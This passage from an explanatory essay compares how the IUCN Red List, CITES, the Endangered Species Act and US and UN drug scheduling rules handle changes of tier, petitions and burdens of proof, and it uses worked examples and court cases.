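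The thresholds look more exact than the evidence usually is. Under criterion A, assessors may use a decline that they have inferred from shrinking habitat or only suspect from the state of the trade. But numerical thresholds make disagreements easier to locate, because two assessors who put a species in different categories can find the estimate on which they differ. Under the ESA, officials may agree on every number and still disagree about whether a species is "in danger of extinction".

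### A worked example and the five-year rule

This example uses an invented bird with a generation length of eight years, so criterion A looks back 24 years. The bird has a wide range and a stable population of 100,000 adults until 2000. Trappers then reduce the population by 5,000 a year until 2012, when enforcement cuts trapping sharply without ending it. The population then grows by 2,000 a year. Assessors review the bird every year, and only criterion A is relevant.

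| Year | Adults | Adults 24 years earlier | Fall | Category the numbers support | Category on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 70,000 | 100,000 | 30% | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| 2010 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50% | Endangered | Endangered |
| 2012 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 60% | Endangered | Endangered |
| 2018 | 52,000 | 100,000 | 48% | Vulnerable | Endangered |
| 2023 | 62,000 | 100,000 | 38% | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
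| 2026 | 68,000 | 90,000 | 24% | Not threatened | Vulnerable |
| 2031 | 78,000 | 65,000 | None | Not threatened | Least Concern |

Under the IUCN guidelines, assessors should move a declining species to a higher threat category without delay. They may move a recovering species to a lower one only when it has met none of the higher category's criteria for at least five years, so its listing lags behind its recovery. The bird therefore stays listed as Endangered until 2023, although it stops qualifying in 2018.

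The wait is justified because animal numbers fluctuate, and one good breeding season could otherwise take a species out of a category that it would re-enter the next year. An unnecessary delay also usually does less harm than withdrawing attention too early. But the wait is the same however good the evidence is, so a species with an excellent annual census waits as long as one counted only occasionally. In the meantime, the list overstates the danger to the well-monitored species, which may draw money away from species in more trouble.

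The example also shows a weakness in criterion A. In 2026 the bird no longer qualifies as Vulnerable, although its population is still 32 per cent below its original number. Part of the apparent improvement arises because the 24-year period has moved forward and now starts from a population that had already shrunk. Some species in this position qualify under the other criteria, but one that is still numerous and widespread does not.

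If enforcement had ended the trapping altogether, higher thresholds would have applied. When the causes of a decline are reversible, understood and over, the population must have fallen by at least 50 per cent for a species to be Vulnerable and 70 per cent for it to be Endangered. The bird's 60 per cent fall would then support only Vulnerable, though the five-year wait would still apply before assessors could change the label.

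A species can move down the Red List by more than one category at a time. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reports that in the October 2025 update the green turtle moved from Endangered to Least Concern, three categories lower, while three species of Arctic seal moved closer to extinction.

### Genuine and non-genuine changes

A change of category may reflect what has happened to the species or only what people know about it. The Red List calls the first a genuine change. A non-genuine change has some other cause, and assessors have to record which one:

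- new information, such as the discovery of another population
- a mistake or incorrect data in the earlier assessment
- a revision of the criteria
- a change in taxonomy, for instance when biologists split one species into two

The five-year wait before a downgrade does not apply if the earlier category was wrong. Assessors can correct the error as soon as they have checked the species against all the criteria again. Anyone who wants a quick downgrade therefore has a reason to argue that the earlier category was a mistake rather than that the species has recovered.

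The distinction matters even more for the Red List Index, which tracks how the extinction risk of a whole group, such as birds or corals, changes over time. Each species gets a weight according to its category: 0 for Least Concern, 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered, 4 for Critically Endangered and 5 for Extinct. The index is then

1 − (sum of the weights) ÷ (5 × number of species).

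It equals 1 if every species is of Least Concern and 0 if all are extinct.

In a group of ten species, with eight of Least Concern, one Vulnerable and one Endangered, the weights add up to 5, so the index is 1 − 5/50, or 0.90. If the Endangered species recovers to Vulnerable, the sum falls to 4 and the index rises to 0.92. If the species instead moves to Vulnerable because surveyors found a second population that had been there all along, an index based on the published categories would rise by the same amount, even though the species' status had not improved. Analysts avoid this error by treating the species as Vulnerable at the earlier date too, which makes the index 0.92 at both dates.

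Without that correction, the index would partly measure how much fieldwork biologists had done. The index still depends on judgement, because a recorded decline can reflect both a real decline and better counting, and assessors have to pick one main reason. The five-year rule also delays rises in the index, since a recovery can raise it only once the species has changed category.

The ESA regulations in force in June 2026 draw roughly the same distinction, separating species that have recovered from those that new information shows never needed listing. The 2025 proposal would merge the two categories. That would make it harder to count how many species left the list because conservation worked, though it would not change which species leave.

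### The CITES safeguards on downgrades

To qualify for Appendix I, a species affected by trade must also meet at least one of three biological criteria: a small wild population, a restricted range or a marked decline. The first two carry further conditions. CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)* gives the details, in the 2013 version of a text that the member countries revised again in 2016. The countries aim to base amendments on sound science while also taking "socio-economic factors" into account. The ESA forbids considering such factors in a listing decision.

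The resolution gives some numbers, but only as examples, because no figure suits every species. A marked historical decline generally means a fall to between 5 and 30 per cent of a population's baseline, which should go as far back as the data allow. This avoids the Red List's problem of starting from an already shrunken population. The invented bird never fell below 40 per cent of its original number, so it would not meet this guideline. It could still qualify under the resolution's separate guideline for recent rates of decline.

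When the evidence is uncertain, member countries must act in the best interest of the species and take measures in proportion to the risk. A species can enter Appendix I if it is "likely to meet" one of the biological criteria, but to move it down, a country needs enough data to show that it meets none of them.

Even that is not sufficient. Annex 4 of the resolution allows a transfer to Appendix II only if one of these safeguards is also in place:

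- Traders do not want the species, and moving it would neither stimulate trade in another Appendix I species nor make the rules for one harder to enforce.
- Traders probably do want it, but the conference is satisfied that the countries where it lives manage it properly and enforce the treaty.
- The proposal includes an export quota or another special measure, backed by effective enforcement.

There is a separate route for ranching schemes, in which people raise animals taken from the wild as eggs or young.

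These safeguards matter because a species may owe its recovery to the trade ban that a downgrade would lift. Biological evidence about its present numbers cannot show what will happen once trade reopens, so the conference also needs evidence about demand and enforcement.

The treaty also limits how far a species can move at once. Member countries must first move an Appendix I species to Appendix II and monitor the effect of trade on it for at least two intervals between conferences before they can remove it from the lists. Conferences are about three years apart, so this takes about six years. The aim is to test looser controls before ending them, which serves no purpose for an extinct species such as the Caribbean monk seal. A species that is only "possibly extinct" should stay in Appendix I if trade could harm it on rediscovery.

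Under CITES, countries should not remove a species from Appendix II if it would probably qualify for the appendices again in the near future. They also should not remove it if a CITES review of heavily traded species has recommended action on it within the last two intervals between conferences.

Annex 4 also covers species that moved down under a quota or special measure. If a country breaks the conditions and the treaty's officials cannot resolve the problem, a standing committee may recommend that other countries suspend trade in CITES species with it. The committee can also ask for a proposal to return the population to Appendix I. A quota with an end date drops to zero on that date, stopping the trade, unless the conference has set a new one.

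### The peregrine falcon at Samarkand

The 2025 CITES conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, applied these rules to the peregrine falcon. Pesticides nearly wiped out the species in the mid-twentieth century, but it has since recovered. It is now the most widespread raptor on Earth, with 19 subspecies and populations on every continent except Antarctica, according to Mongabay's *Peregrine falcons retain trade protections despite downlisting bid by Canada and US* (2025). The Red List classifies it as Least Concern.

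Canada first proposed moving the peregrine to Appendix II in 2016, but other countries complained that it had not consulted them enough. It tried again with a notification that CITES (2024) circulated to member countries. Canada argued that the species no longer met the biological criteria for Appendix I and that Appendix II would be proportionate protection. The United States joined Canada in the formal proposal, published as CITES's *Consideration of Proposals for Amendment of Appendices I and II* (2025).

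In the debate, recorded in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 3 December 2025* (2025), Kuwait, the United Kingdom and China were among the supporters of the move. Djibouti, the European Union and Argentina led the opposition, arguing that there were too few global data to justify it. New Zealand suggested a compromise, a zero export quota for wild-caught birds in commercial trade, and the committee added it to the proposal. BirdLife International, which assesses birds for the Red List, acknowledged that some of the data behind the 2021 assessment were poor but said that current data still pointed to Least Concern.

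The committee rejected the amended proposal in a secret ballot, with 61 votes in favour, 74 against and seven abstentions. The proposal needed 90 votes for a two-thirds majority.

The opponents' doubts about the data were reasonable. Falcon scientists had criticised the Canadian argument before the conference, and a species can be secure worldwide while some of its subspecies are not, so a global category of Least Concern does not show that every population could withstand trade. But the zero quota would have kept commercial trade in wild-caught birds closed, so the risk of legal trade alone doesn't easily explain the refusal. Opponents may have doubted that officials could tell a wild falcon from a captive-bred one, or wanted better data before making any change. Voters in a secret ballot give no reasons, so Canada and the United States cannot tell from the result what further evidence would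 win the vote.

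## Who can ask for a change of tier, and who decides?

Canada and the United States could put the peregrine falcon's listing to a vote at Samarkand because both are members of CITES. A biologist with the same evidence would first have had to persuade a member government to make the proposal. American law, by contrast, lets outsiders ask directly for a change to a drug's schedule or a species' listing.

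| Regime | Who may ask for a change | Who decides | What someone who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Substances Act | The DEA, HHS or any interested party | The DEA | Go to a federal appeals court |
| Endangered Species Act | The listing agencies or any interested person | The Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Marine Fisheries Service | Go to a federal court, including over a missed deadline |
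| Single Convention | A member country or the World Health Organization (WHO) | The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, on WHO advice | Member countries can ask another UN body to review the change |
| CITES Appendices I and II | A member country | The conference, by two-thirds of votes cast | Member countries can opt out of the change |
| Red List | Anyone can challenge a category | IUCN assessors, then a standards committee | Submit new evidence |

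Anyone can challenge a species' category on the Red List, but only on the basis of the List's own criteria. For example, a fishing company can argue that assessors overestimated the decline of a tuna species, but not that listing it as threatened would lead to job losses.

Under the Controlled Substances Act (CSA), the DEA may deny a petition if its grounds "are not sufficient to justify the initiation of proceedings". The petitioner can then go to court, but the Congressional Research Service notes that judges will overturn the denial only if it is arbitrary and capricious, which is hard to show. People who want to challenge a drug's schedule in court generally have to petition the DEA first. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York told a group of marijuana patients and businesspeople to file such a petition. The judges were troubled by the DEA's history of delay, so they kept the lawsuit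 open in case the agency was slow again. The group never petitioned, and the court dismissed the lawsuit.

### An Endangered Species Act petition

People can petition under the Endangered Species Act (ESA) to list, reclassify or delist a species. In its 90-day finding on a listing petition, the Fish and Wildlife Service decides whether the petition contains "substantial information" that listing may be warranted. The Service asks whether a reasonable person would find the information sufficient, according to Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues (2026) in *How many species in the United States warrant consideration for Endangered Species*. They all work for the Center for Biological Diversity, a group that petitions and sues to get species listed.

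A well-documented petition can usually pass this test. In a single 2010 petition, the Center asked the Service to list 404 water-dependent species from the southeastern states, and 374 of them passed. Ten failed because the information was insufficient or counted against listing. The remaining 20 were either extinct or already candidates for listing.

If a species passes, the Service reviews its status and makes the 12-month finding, which has three possible outcomes:

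- Not warranted. The process ends, though the petitioner can challenge the finding in court.
- Warranted. The Service publishes a proposed rule, asks independent specialists to review it and takes public comments for 60 days. If it goes ahead, the listing takes effect 30 days after the final rule.
- Warranted but precluded. The species becomes a candidate and waits behind more urgent proposals. The Service can choose this outcome only if it is making "expeditious progress" on its lists.

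Few species are now candidates. Greenwald and colleagues counted 16, all foreign. American species are mostly waiting at an earlier stage, for an overdue 12-month finding. This matters legally because the ESA lets the Service postpone a warranted listing to work on more urgent ones, but doesn't let it make the finding late.

Petitioners can sue over a missed deadline, though winning does not guarantee a quick decision. The Service received a petition for the Rio Grande chub, a small fish, in September 2013 and did not make its 90-day finding until March 2016. When the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided *WildEarth Guardians v. Haaland* in 2021, the 12-month finding was seven years late, and the Service did not dispute that it had missed the deadline. The petitioner wanted findings on the chub and three other fish within nine months. The judge accepted the Service's proposed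 dates, which were September 2023 for two of the other fish and June 2024 for the chub and the remaining one.

The CSA sets no comparable timetable for answering a petition, so a petitioner waiting for the DEA cannot sue over a missed deadline and has to persuade a court that the delay has become unreasonable.

### The marijuana petitions, 1972 to 2016

NORML and two other groups filed the first petition to reschedule marijuana in May 1972, just over a year after the CSA took effect. They asked for marijuana to be freed from all controls or moved to Schedule V. The DEA's predecessor refused to accept the petition, saying the Single Convention left it no power to grant the request.

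The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, then sent the case back in 1974, 1977 and 1980, according to *In The Matter Of Marijuana Rescheduling Petition* (Young, 1988). In 1977, it ordered the DEA to get a scientific evaluation from the health department. The department advised keeping marijuana in Schedule I, and ten days later the DEA denied the petition without a further hearing. In 1980 the judges wrote that they "regrettably" had to remind both agencies to follow the court's instructions. The DEA did not ask for a new hearing until 1986.

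Francis Young, the DEA's administrative law judge, conducted that hearing. By then NORML was asking only for Schedule II, and all sides had agreed that marijuana had a high potential for abuse. They still disagreed about whether it had an accepted medical use and whether patients could use it safely under supervision. Young took evidence in three cities and recommended Schedule II in September 1988.

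Young reached this conclusion by asking whether a significant minority of doctors had accepted marijuana, rather than whether the studies justified their accepting it. Cancer specialists had told him that marijuana relieved the nausea and vomiting caused by chemotherapy, sometimes when other drugs failed. But he found the evidence insufficient for glaucoma. His test resembles the first half of the one HHS used in 2023.

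An administrative law judge can only recommend, and in December 1989 the DEA's administrator rejected Young's recommendation, calling Young's standard "preposterous". The administrator used eight criteria of his own and gave most weight to the lack of controlled trials. The D.C. Circuit largely sided with the administrator in *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1991), holding that the DEA could decide how much weight to give scientific uncertainty and doctors' experience.

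But the court objected to three of the eight criteria: general availability of the drug, recognition of its use in standard medical reference works, and use by a substantial share of doctors. A Schedule I drug could hardly meet these, because the schedule exists partly to stop doctors from obtaining a drug easily. In 1992 a new administrator explained that the agency had not relied on two of the three and had applied the third only because marijuana's chemistry was not well enough known. He adopted the five-part test and denied the petition again. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1994), almost 22 years after NORML had filed.

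The DEA denied four more petitions over the next two decades. Its *Notice of Denial of Petition* (2001) rejected one from Jon Gettman. Courthouse News reported the end of another, from a coalition of nonprofit groups. The DEA's *Denial of Petition To Initiate Proceedings To Reschedule Marijuana* (2016) rejected one from Bryan Krumm. Rosenberg (2016), then acting head of the DEA, wrote to the governors of Rhode Island and Washington, whose predecessors had filed the last of the four.

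| Petitioner | Filed | DEA's final denial | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORML and two other groups | May 1972 | March 1992 | Almost 20 years |
| Jon Gettman | July 1995 | March 2001 | Over 5 years |
| Coalition to Reschedule Cannabis | 2002 | 2011 | About 9 years |
| Bryan Krumm | December 2009 | July 2016 | Over 6 years |
| Governors of Rhode Island and Washington | November 2011 | July 2016 | Over 4 years |

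The DEA accepted the coalition's petition in April 2003 and 15 months later asked HHS for an evaluation. HHS replied in December 2006. The DEA then had the scientific advice it needed, but it took more than four more years to deny the petition.

When the coalition sued, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit (2013) upheld the DEA's denial. The judges had to decide only whether the denial was arbitrary, not whether marijuana had medical uses. A petitioner with a reasonable scientific case can therefore still lose in court if the agency's view is also reasonable.

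The health department also sided against the petitioners, advising in 1979, 2006 and 2015 that marijuana stay in Schedule I. The DEA was therefore not overruling the government's scientists in those cases, and the Government Accountability Office later found that the two agencies nearly always agree. In its 2016 denial, the DEA added that the Single Convention ruled out any schedule looser than II, which would have defeated the coalition's request for Schedule III, IV or V whatever the science showed. The Justice Department's 2026 order avoided this problem through its separate permit requirement.

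None of the five petitions moved marijuana out of Schedule I, and the partial move in 2026 followed a review that a president had requested. The petitions did force the DEA to consult the health department and to explain criteria that no Schedule I drug could meet. But the right to petition gave outsiders little power over the result while both agencies opposed a change.

### How well outsiders choose

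Some critics argue that petitions and citizen lawsuits distract agencies from the cases experts would put first, a complaint Biber and Brosi set out in *Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts*. For endangered species, critics also suspect that campaigners choose species in order to block building projects. In 2011 the Fish and Wildlife Service asked Congress to cap its spending on answering petitions.

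The biologist Berry Brosi and the legal scholar Eric Biber tested these complaints in a 2012 study in *Science*. They divided 913 American land and freshwater species listed since 1986 into those that outsiders had petitioned or sued over and those the Service had chosen itself. Then they compared the two groups using the Service's scores for how threatened each species was and whether protecting it conflicted with development.

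The species that outsiders chose were more threatened on average. The difference came mainly from species that had been the subject of lawsuits, which were significantly more threatened than the rest. Petitioned species were about as threatened as those without a petition. The outsiders' choices were also more likely to conflict with development, and more of them were subspecies rather than full species, so critics may be right that campaigners choose strategically. But even among species that conflicted with development, those chosen by outsiders were more threatened.

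One explanation is that campaign groups have little money and save their lawsuits for strong cases. Another is that officials avoid species whose protection would anger developers, and outsiders then seek protection for those species. The study cannot separate the two explanations, but either would be a reason to keep allowing petitions.

Gary Frazer, who ran the Service's endangered species programme, called citizen involvement "valuable and useful" (Thompson 2012, *Citizen provision found beneficial to US Endangered Species Act*). A writer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents property owners against the government, disagreed with Brosi and Biber on some points but said anecdotal evidence supported their conclusions.

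The study's main weakness is that it covers only species that were eventually listed. It leaves out petitions for species that turned out to be secure, which also take up officials' time. Brosi and Biber partly addressed this by showing that the Service eventually listed a higher proportion of petitioned species than of its own candidates, although the data did not allow a statistical test.

Fifteen years after the Center petitioned for 404 species, Greenwald and colleagues report, the Service had listed 51 of them, refused 71 and had yet to decide on 159. The Center had withdrawn another 139 from the petition because biologists had reclassified them, found more populations or concluded that the threats had lessened. These figures add up to 420, so some species are presumably counted twice. The Service listed about two in five of the species it had decided on.

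That is a modest success rate for a lot of work. Greenwald and colleagues reply that the work was worthwhile because the petition prompted much of the research that showed which species were secure. That is a fair point, but the complaint about priorities remains, because the Service might have learned more by studying other species first. The problem could also grow. The same researchers have identified 2,204 more species that may deserve protection. At the Service's average rate since 1973, 32 listings a year, it would need almost 70 years to list them all.

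Petitioners have more control over which species the Service considers than over when it decides. The Service publishes a workplan that ranks overdue decisions by its own priorities, and the judge in the Rio Grande chub case deferred to those priorities. Saltzburg, a lawyer at the campaign group Defenders of Wildlife, describes the group's April 2022 petition for the pinyon jay, a western bird that has declined by more than 80 per cent by some estimates. The "90-day" finding took more than 15 months, and the Service then scheduled the main decision for the 2028 fiscal year at the earliest, citing a staff shortage. Saltzburg is not a neutral observer, but she quotes an internal email in which an official discussed "how far down the road we can kick" the decision.

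### When experts advise and politicians decide

Under the Single Convention, the WHO reviews the evidence on a drug and makes a recommendation, and the 53-country Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on it. The Commission can accept or reject the recommendation but cannot choose a different schedule.

The WHO began its scientific review of cannabis in December 2016, according to *CND monitor* (2022), and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted on its recommendations four years later. One was to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, where it had been alongside heroin for 59 years, as UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful* notes. The Commission's *Deletion of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV* (2020) records 27 votes in favour, 25 against and one abstention. If one supporter had voted against, there would have been no majority. Under the two-thirds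 rule that CITES uses, the proposal would have needed at least 35 votes.

The Commission rejected the WHO's other five cannabis recommendations, according to MJBizDaily's *United Nations approves WHO recommendation to reschedule cannabis in historic vote*. The one it accepted changed little in law, because cannabis stayed in the treaty's Schedule I. Global Initiative's *Cannabis re-classification confirmed in knife-edge vote* calls the reform technical but politically significant. The United States voted in favour, although marijuana was still in the strictest schedule under its own law.

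In Britain, politicians have overruled expert advice to make controls stricter. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 puts drugs in three classes, from A, the strictest, to C. Ministers must consult the expert Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they move a drug, but they do not have to follow its advice. Parliament must then approve the change.

The government moved cannabis from Class B to Class C in 2004 and later asked the council to look at it again. In 2008 most of the council's members advised leaving it in Class C, but the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, decided to return it to Class B. The change took effect in January 2009 and raised the maximum prison sentence for possession from two years to five. Later that year her successor dismissed the council's chair, David Nutt, who had publicly criticised the decision.

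Smith argued that the government should be cautious because stronger varieties had become common and nobody yet knew their long-term effects on mental health. The council had considered the same risks. Smith and the council disagreed less about the studies than about how much uncertainty would justify heavier penalties, and there is a good case for leaving that judgement to an elected minister. But a minister can also describe a decision made for other reasons as caution. If an advisory council publishes its reasoning, as this one did, outsiders can at least see where the minister departed from it.

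American drug law gives the experts more power than British law does, because HHS can veto controls on a drug, while a British minister faces no such veto. In the UN system, the WHO can block a change by declining to recommend it, but it cannot make the Commission adopt one.

### Voting and opting out under CITES

A country that wants to amend Appendix I or II must send its proposal to the treaty's secretariat at least 150 days before the conference. The secretariat circulates the proposal to the other members and gives its own recommendation. Members don't have to follow this advice when they vote, and a little over a third of the voters can block a well-supported proposal because they distrust the data or want to protect a trade.

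A country that loses a vote can enter a reservation, a formal notice that it does not accept the amendment. The other members then treat it as a non-member for trade in that species. Any member can enter a reservation during the 90 days between the end of the conference and the date the amendment takes effect. The whale shark, for example, moved to Appendix I in March 2026 after a vote the previous December.

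One country's reservation is of limited use, because countries that accepted the listing still have to apply it to their own imports. But two countries with reservations on the same species can trade it with each other. Iceland and Japan both have reservations on the Appendix I listing of the fin whale, and Iceland has exported fin whale meat to Japan.

Reservations make it easier for countries to stay in the treaty after losing a vote, but they weaken an upgrade most when the countries with the strongest commercial interest opt out. Countries that oppose a downgrade do not need a reservation, because CITES allows every member to keep its own stricter rules, including a complete import ban.

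## Who carries the burden of proof when the evidence is thin?

Petition rights and voting rules settle who can seek a change of tier. Whether the change happens often depends on how officials have to treat doubt, because they rarely know as much about a drug or a species as they would like. A burden of proof has three parts:

- who has to produce the evidence
- how strong the evidence has to be
- which tier the item stays in if nobody produces evidence that strong

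The last of these is the default. A high standard of evidence hurts only the side that loses by default, so the parts have to be considered together.

| Change | Who must produce the evidence | How strong it must be | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug out of Schedule I | Whoever wants the move, usually a petitioner | Under the DEA's five-part test, adequate and well-controlled studies | Stays in Schedule I |
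| Uncontrolled drug into a schedule | The DEA, with HHS | Substantial evidence of a potential for abuse | Stays uncontrolled |
| Species onto the US list | A petitioner at first, then the agency | Substantial information, then the best available data | Stays unprotected |
| Species off the US list | The agency | The best available data | Stays listed |
| Species into CITES Appendix I | The proposing country | The species is likely to meet a biological criterion | Stays where it is |
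| Species from CITES Appendix I to II | The proposing country | Enough data to show that it meets no criterion, plus trade safeguards | Stays in Appendix I |

In every row, an item stays in its existing tier by default, so on paper the burden of proof depends more on its current classification than on the danger it poses.

### Two drugs with equally thin evidence

In January 2025, neither *Salvia divinorum*, a hallucinogenic herb, nor kratom, a tree whose leaves can act as a stimulant or a sedative, was in any federal schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service. The DEA lists both as "drugs of concern". Anyone who wants to control them has to show a potential for abuse, but salvia can stay unscheduled without anyone proving that it is a medicine. Marijuana's supporters had to prove a medical use because Congress had put the drug in Schedule I in 1970, so they were the ones asking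 for a change.

The Administrative Procedure Act likewise puts the burden of proof in formal hearings on whoever proposes a rule, whether the rule would tighten controls or loosen them. At the 2026 marijuana hearing, the burden fell on the DEA, after decades in which petitioners had to make the case against the agency. But the DEA's lawyer told the judge that opponents could not use the hearing to challenge HHS's new standard for medical use, according to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*. If that is right, the DEA had to meet a standard that its opponents could not contest there, and the burden of proof matters much less when the standard is lenient.

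Some exceptions give the hazard more weight than the existing tier. The DEA can use its emergency power to control a new drug before the full evidence is in, and it can sometimes treat an unlisted chemical as controlled because it is a close analogue of a listed drug. Under the CITES criteria, a species needs less evidence to enter Appendix I, the stricter tier, than to leave it. However, the treaty requires a two-thirds vote to change a listing, which favours the status quo.

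### The demand for controlled trials

In 1991 the D.C. Circuit let the DEA insist on scientific proof that marijuana had a medical use, but added that the agency's position might be weaker if virtually all American doctors backed the drug. In 1994 the petitioners argued that the DEA's administrator was biased against them. The court disagreed, finding it reasonable to prefer rigorous proof to anecdotes, even those from respected physicians.

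The D.C. Circuit gave the fullest account of the standard in *Americans for Safe Access v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2013), which concerned a petition that a coalition of nonprofit groups filed in 2002. The petitioners cited more than 200 peer-reviewed studies. The judges replied that peer review offers only a minimal assurance of quality, and that the DEA could ask for studies like those the FDA requires before approving a new drug.

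Drug trials normally have three phases. Phase I tests safety in roughly 20 to 80 people. Phase II explores whether the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients, and Phase III is meant to confirm that it does in as many as several thousand. When the DEA denied the petition in 2011, it found that researchers had completed some Phase I trials of marijuana but none in Phase II or III. The petitioners relied heavily on a 1999 report from the Institute of Medicine, which suggested that cannabis-type drugs might help patients who have pain, nausea and appetite loss at the same time. The DEA read the report as a call for better studies, and the court found that reading fair.

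The judges decided the case on the lack of adequate trials alone, so they did not consider the other four conditions for medical use. They asked whether the DEA had substantial evidence for its position. Because that position was that adequate trials did not exist, the DEA could support it by pointing to the gap in the research.

A petitioner who fails to persuade the DEA about the science can go to court, but must then persuade judges that the DEA's refusal was unreasonable. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit rejected another marijuana case in a short judgment because the petitioner had "failed to show" that the DEA acted arbitrarily.

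The missing trials settled two of the three findings for Schedule I. Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, explains that the DEA judges safety by weighing a drug's risks against its benefits, so a drug with no proven benefit cannot have "accepted safety" either. For the third finding, a high potential for abuse, the DEA relied partly on the large number of people who use marijuana.

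### How Schedule I restricts the research

Schedule I also makes it harder to run the trials that petitioners need. The D.C. Circuit noted in its 1991 opinion that before using a Schedule I drug in research, a doctor needed FDA approval of a scientific protocol, DEA registration, detailed records and secure storage. Large trials are very expensive even without these requirements. A drug can therefore stay in Schedule I because its scheduling discourages the studies needed to move it.

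Courts have dealt with only part of this problem. The three DEA criteria that the judges questioned in 1991 were apparently impossible for a Schedule I drug to meet. Controlled trials are difficult but possible, so the judges let that requirement stand.

At oral argument in October 2012, the petitioners in *Americans for Safe Access* suggested that the government had blocked the research they needed. The D.C. Circuit declined to consider the point because the petitioners had not raised it with the DEA and nothing in the record supported it. The judges still remarked that studies seemed to be missing because nobody had completed them, citing an HHS policy of supporting clinical research on marijuana. That remark should not carry much weight, because neither side had presented evidence on the question.

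The Drug Policy Alliance and MAPS, two groups that campaign for looser drug laws, accuse the DEA of a "decades-long pattern" of acting against the scientific evidence. Their account is one-sided, but the DEA does have conflicting roles. It licenses the people who produce and study Schedule I drugs, and it also decides whether there are enough studies.

There is also good evidence on the other side. The FDA had already approved the cannabidiol medicines that the DEA put in Schedule V in 2018, so a company can take a compound from the marijuana plant through full trials. But that company had a purified product with a consistent dose and could expect to make money from it. The whole plant offers neither a consistent dose nor the prospect of profit. Kreit argues that the plant could never pass the five-part test, because its chemistry will always vary between strains. If so, marijuana would have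 stayed in Schedule I under that test even if every obstacle to research had been removed.

The Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act, which became law in December 2022, made marijuana easier to study. It gives the DEA 60 days to approve a complete research application or ask for more information. The law left marijuana in Schedule I and did not change the standard of proof. HHS recommended Schedule III only nine months later, too soon for large new trials to have made the difference.

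The April 2026 order helped with supply by letting researchers test the products that patients in state programmes use. After five decades of argument over whether the evidence was good enough, the order also used the treaty power to move part of the drug out of Schedule I without anyone having to meet the standard. Neither measure covers other Schedule I drugs.

The legal scholar Mikos (2024) proposes changing the default instead, so that a drug without an accepted medical use would not automatically go in Schedule I. A mild drug with no accepted medical use could then go in a less restrictive schedule without its supporters having to finance trials first. The Controlled Substances Act does not clearly rule this out, since such a drug does not fully match the criteria for any schedule.

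### Delisting without a population count

The West Virginia northern flying squirrel shows that an item can change tiers even when evidence is missing. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the squirrel as endangered in 1985, when scientists had records of only ten living animals. Five years later the Service wrote a recovery plan, as the Endangered Species Act (ESA) requires, with conditions for taking the squirrel off the list. One condition was that populations should be stable or growing in at least 80 per cent of the areas set aside for its recovery.

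By 2006 scientists had caught 1,063 squirrels at 107 sites, but nobody had estimated the total population or its trend. The Service relied instead on "persistence", meaning that people kept catching squirrels at known sites over several generations. It removed the squirrel from the list in 2008. Critics pointed out that squirrels can persist at a site while their numbers fall. A district judge ruled against the Service because it had not met the plan's conditions.

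On appeal, in *Friends of Blackwater v. Salazar* (2012), two of the three D.C. Circuit judges voted to reverse that ruling. They held that a recovery plan's conditions do not bind a delisting decision: "A plan is a statement of intention, not a contract." The Service has to apply the Act's five factors, and a species may recover in a way not covered by the plan.

The judges noted that the Act does not require the Service to carry out new studies to supply the missing population figures. A proper count would have taken many thousands of nest boxes and traps. The Service had listed the squirrel without a population estimate, so it could also delist it without one. Judge Rogers dissented, arguing that persistence showed only that the squirrel was not yet extinct, not that it had recovered.

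The dissent has the stronger scientific argument. The figures of ten squirrels in 1985 and 1,063 captures by 2006 are not directly comparable, because biologists spent the years between looking for the squirrels, and some of the apparent improvement must come from that searching. Still, the captures came from across the squirrel's historic range, which makes imminent extinction less likely.

When the evidence is in doubt, American courts tend to side with the agency, whether it wants to change the existing tier or keep it. The burden of proof therefore does not always fall on whoever wants a change. The squirrel came off the list even though no one had counted it, because the judges asked only whether the Service's conclusion was reasonable. In the marijuana cases, judges deferred to the DEA's decision to leave the drug where it was. The existing tier matters most before a case gets to court,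 when the agency can decline to act.

In *Blackwater*, the majority found the Act ambiguous about recovery plans and accepted the Service's reading as permissible. That part of the ruling may be less secure now that courts no longer defer to agencies on ambiguous laws.

### The wolf and grizzly cases

Judges have rejected several better-known delistings. In *Humane Society v. Zinke* (2017), the D.C. Circuit overturned the delisting of gray wolves around the western Great Lakes because the Service had not properly considered what would happen to wolves outside that population, or how much of its historical range the species had lost. In 2022 a federal judge in California overturned a broader delisting that covered nearly all gray wolves in the lower 48 states.

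The Service took the grizzly bears around Yellowstone off the list in 2017, and a federal judge in Montana put them back the next year. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, largely agreed in *Crow Indian Tribe v. United States* (2020). It found that no enforceable measures protected the bears' long-term genetic health. It also objected that the Service had dropped a commitment to adjust its population targets if scientists changed how they counted bears. A new method might produce a higher count for the same population, and officials could then allow more deaths while still appearing to meet the old target.

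Under these rulings, an agency can delist a species on incomplete data, but it has to address the risks that the data already show. The rulings did not create a heavier burden for delisting. The Service had explained why it could not count the squirrels, but it did not adequately address known problems in the wolf and grizzly cases.

### The right whale and the benefit of the doubt

American judges have discussed scientific doubt most directly in a case about federal agencies' duty under the ESA not to license activities likely to jeopardise a listed species, rather than about listing itself. The National Marine Fisheries Service assesses a fishery's effects in a document called a biological opinion.

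The D.C. Circuit's *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023) concerned the North Atlantic right whale. The population was almost 500 in 2011 and about 368 in a 2022 assessment. Most of the whales die from being hit by ships or entangled in fishing gear, and the Fisheries Service had to estimate how many deaths American lobster and crab gear caused.

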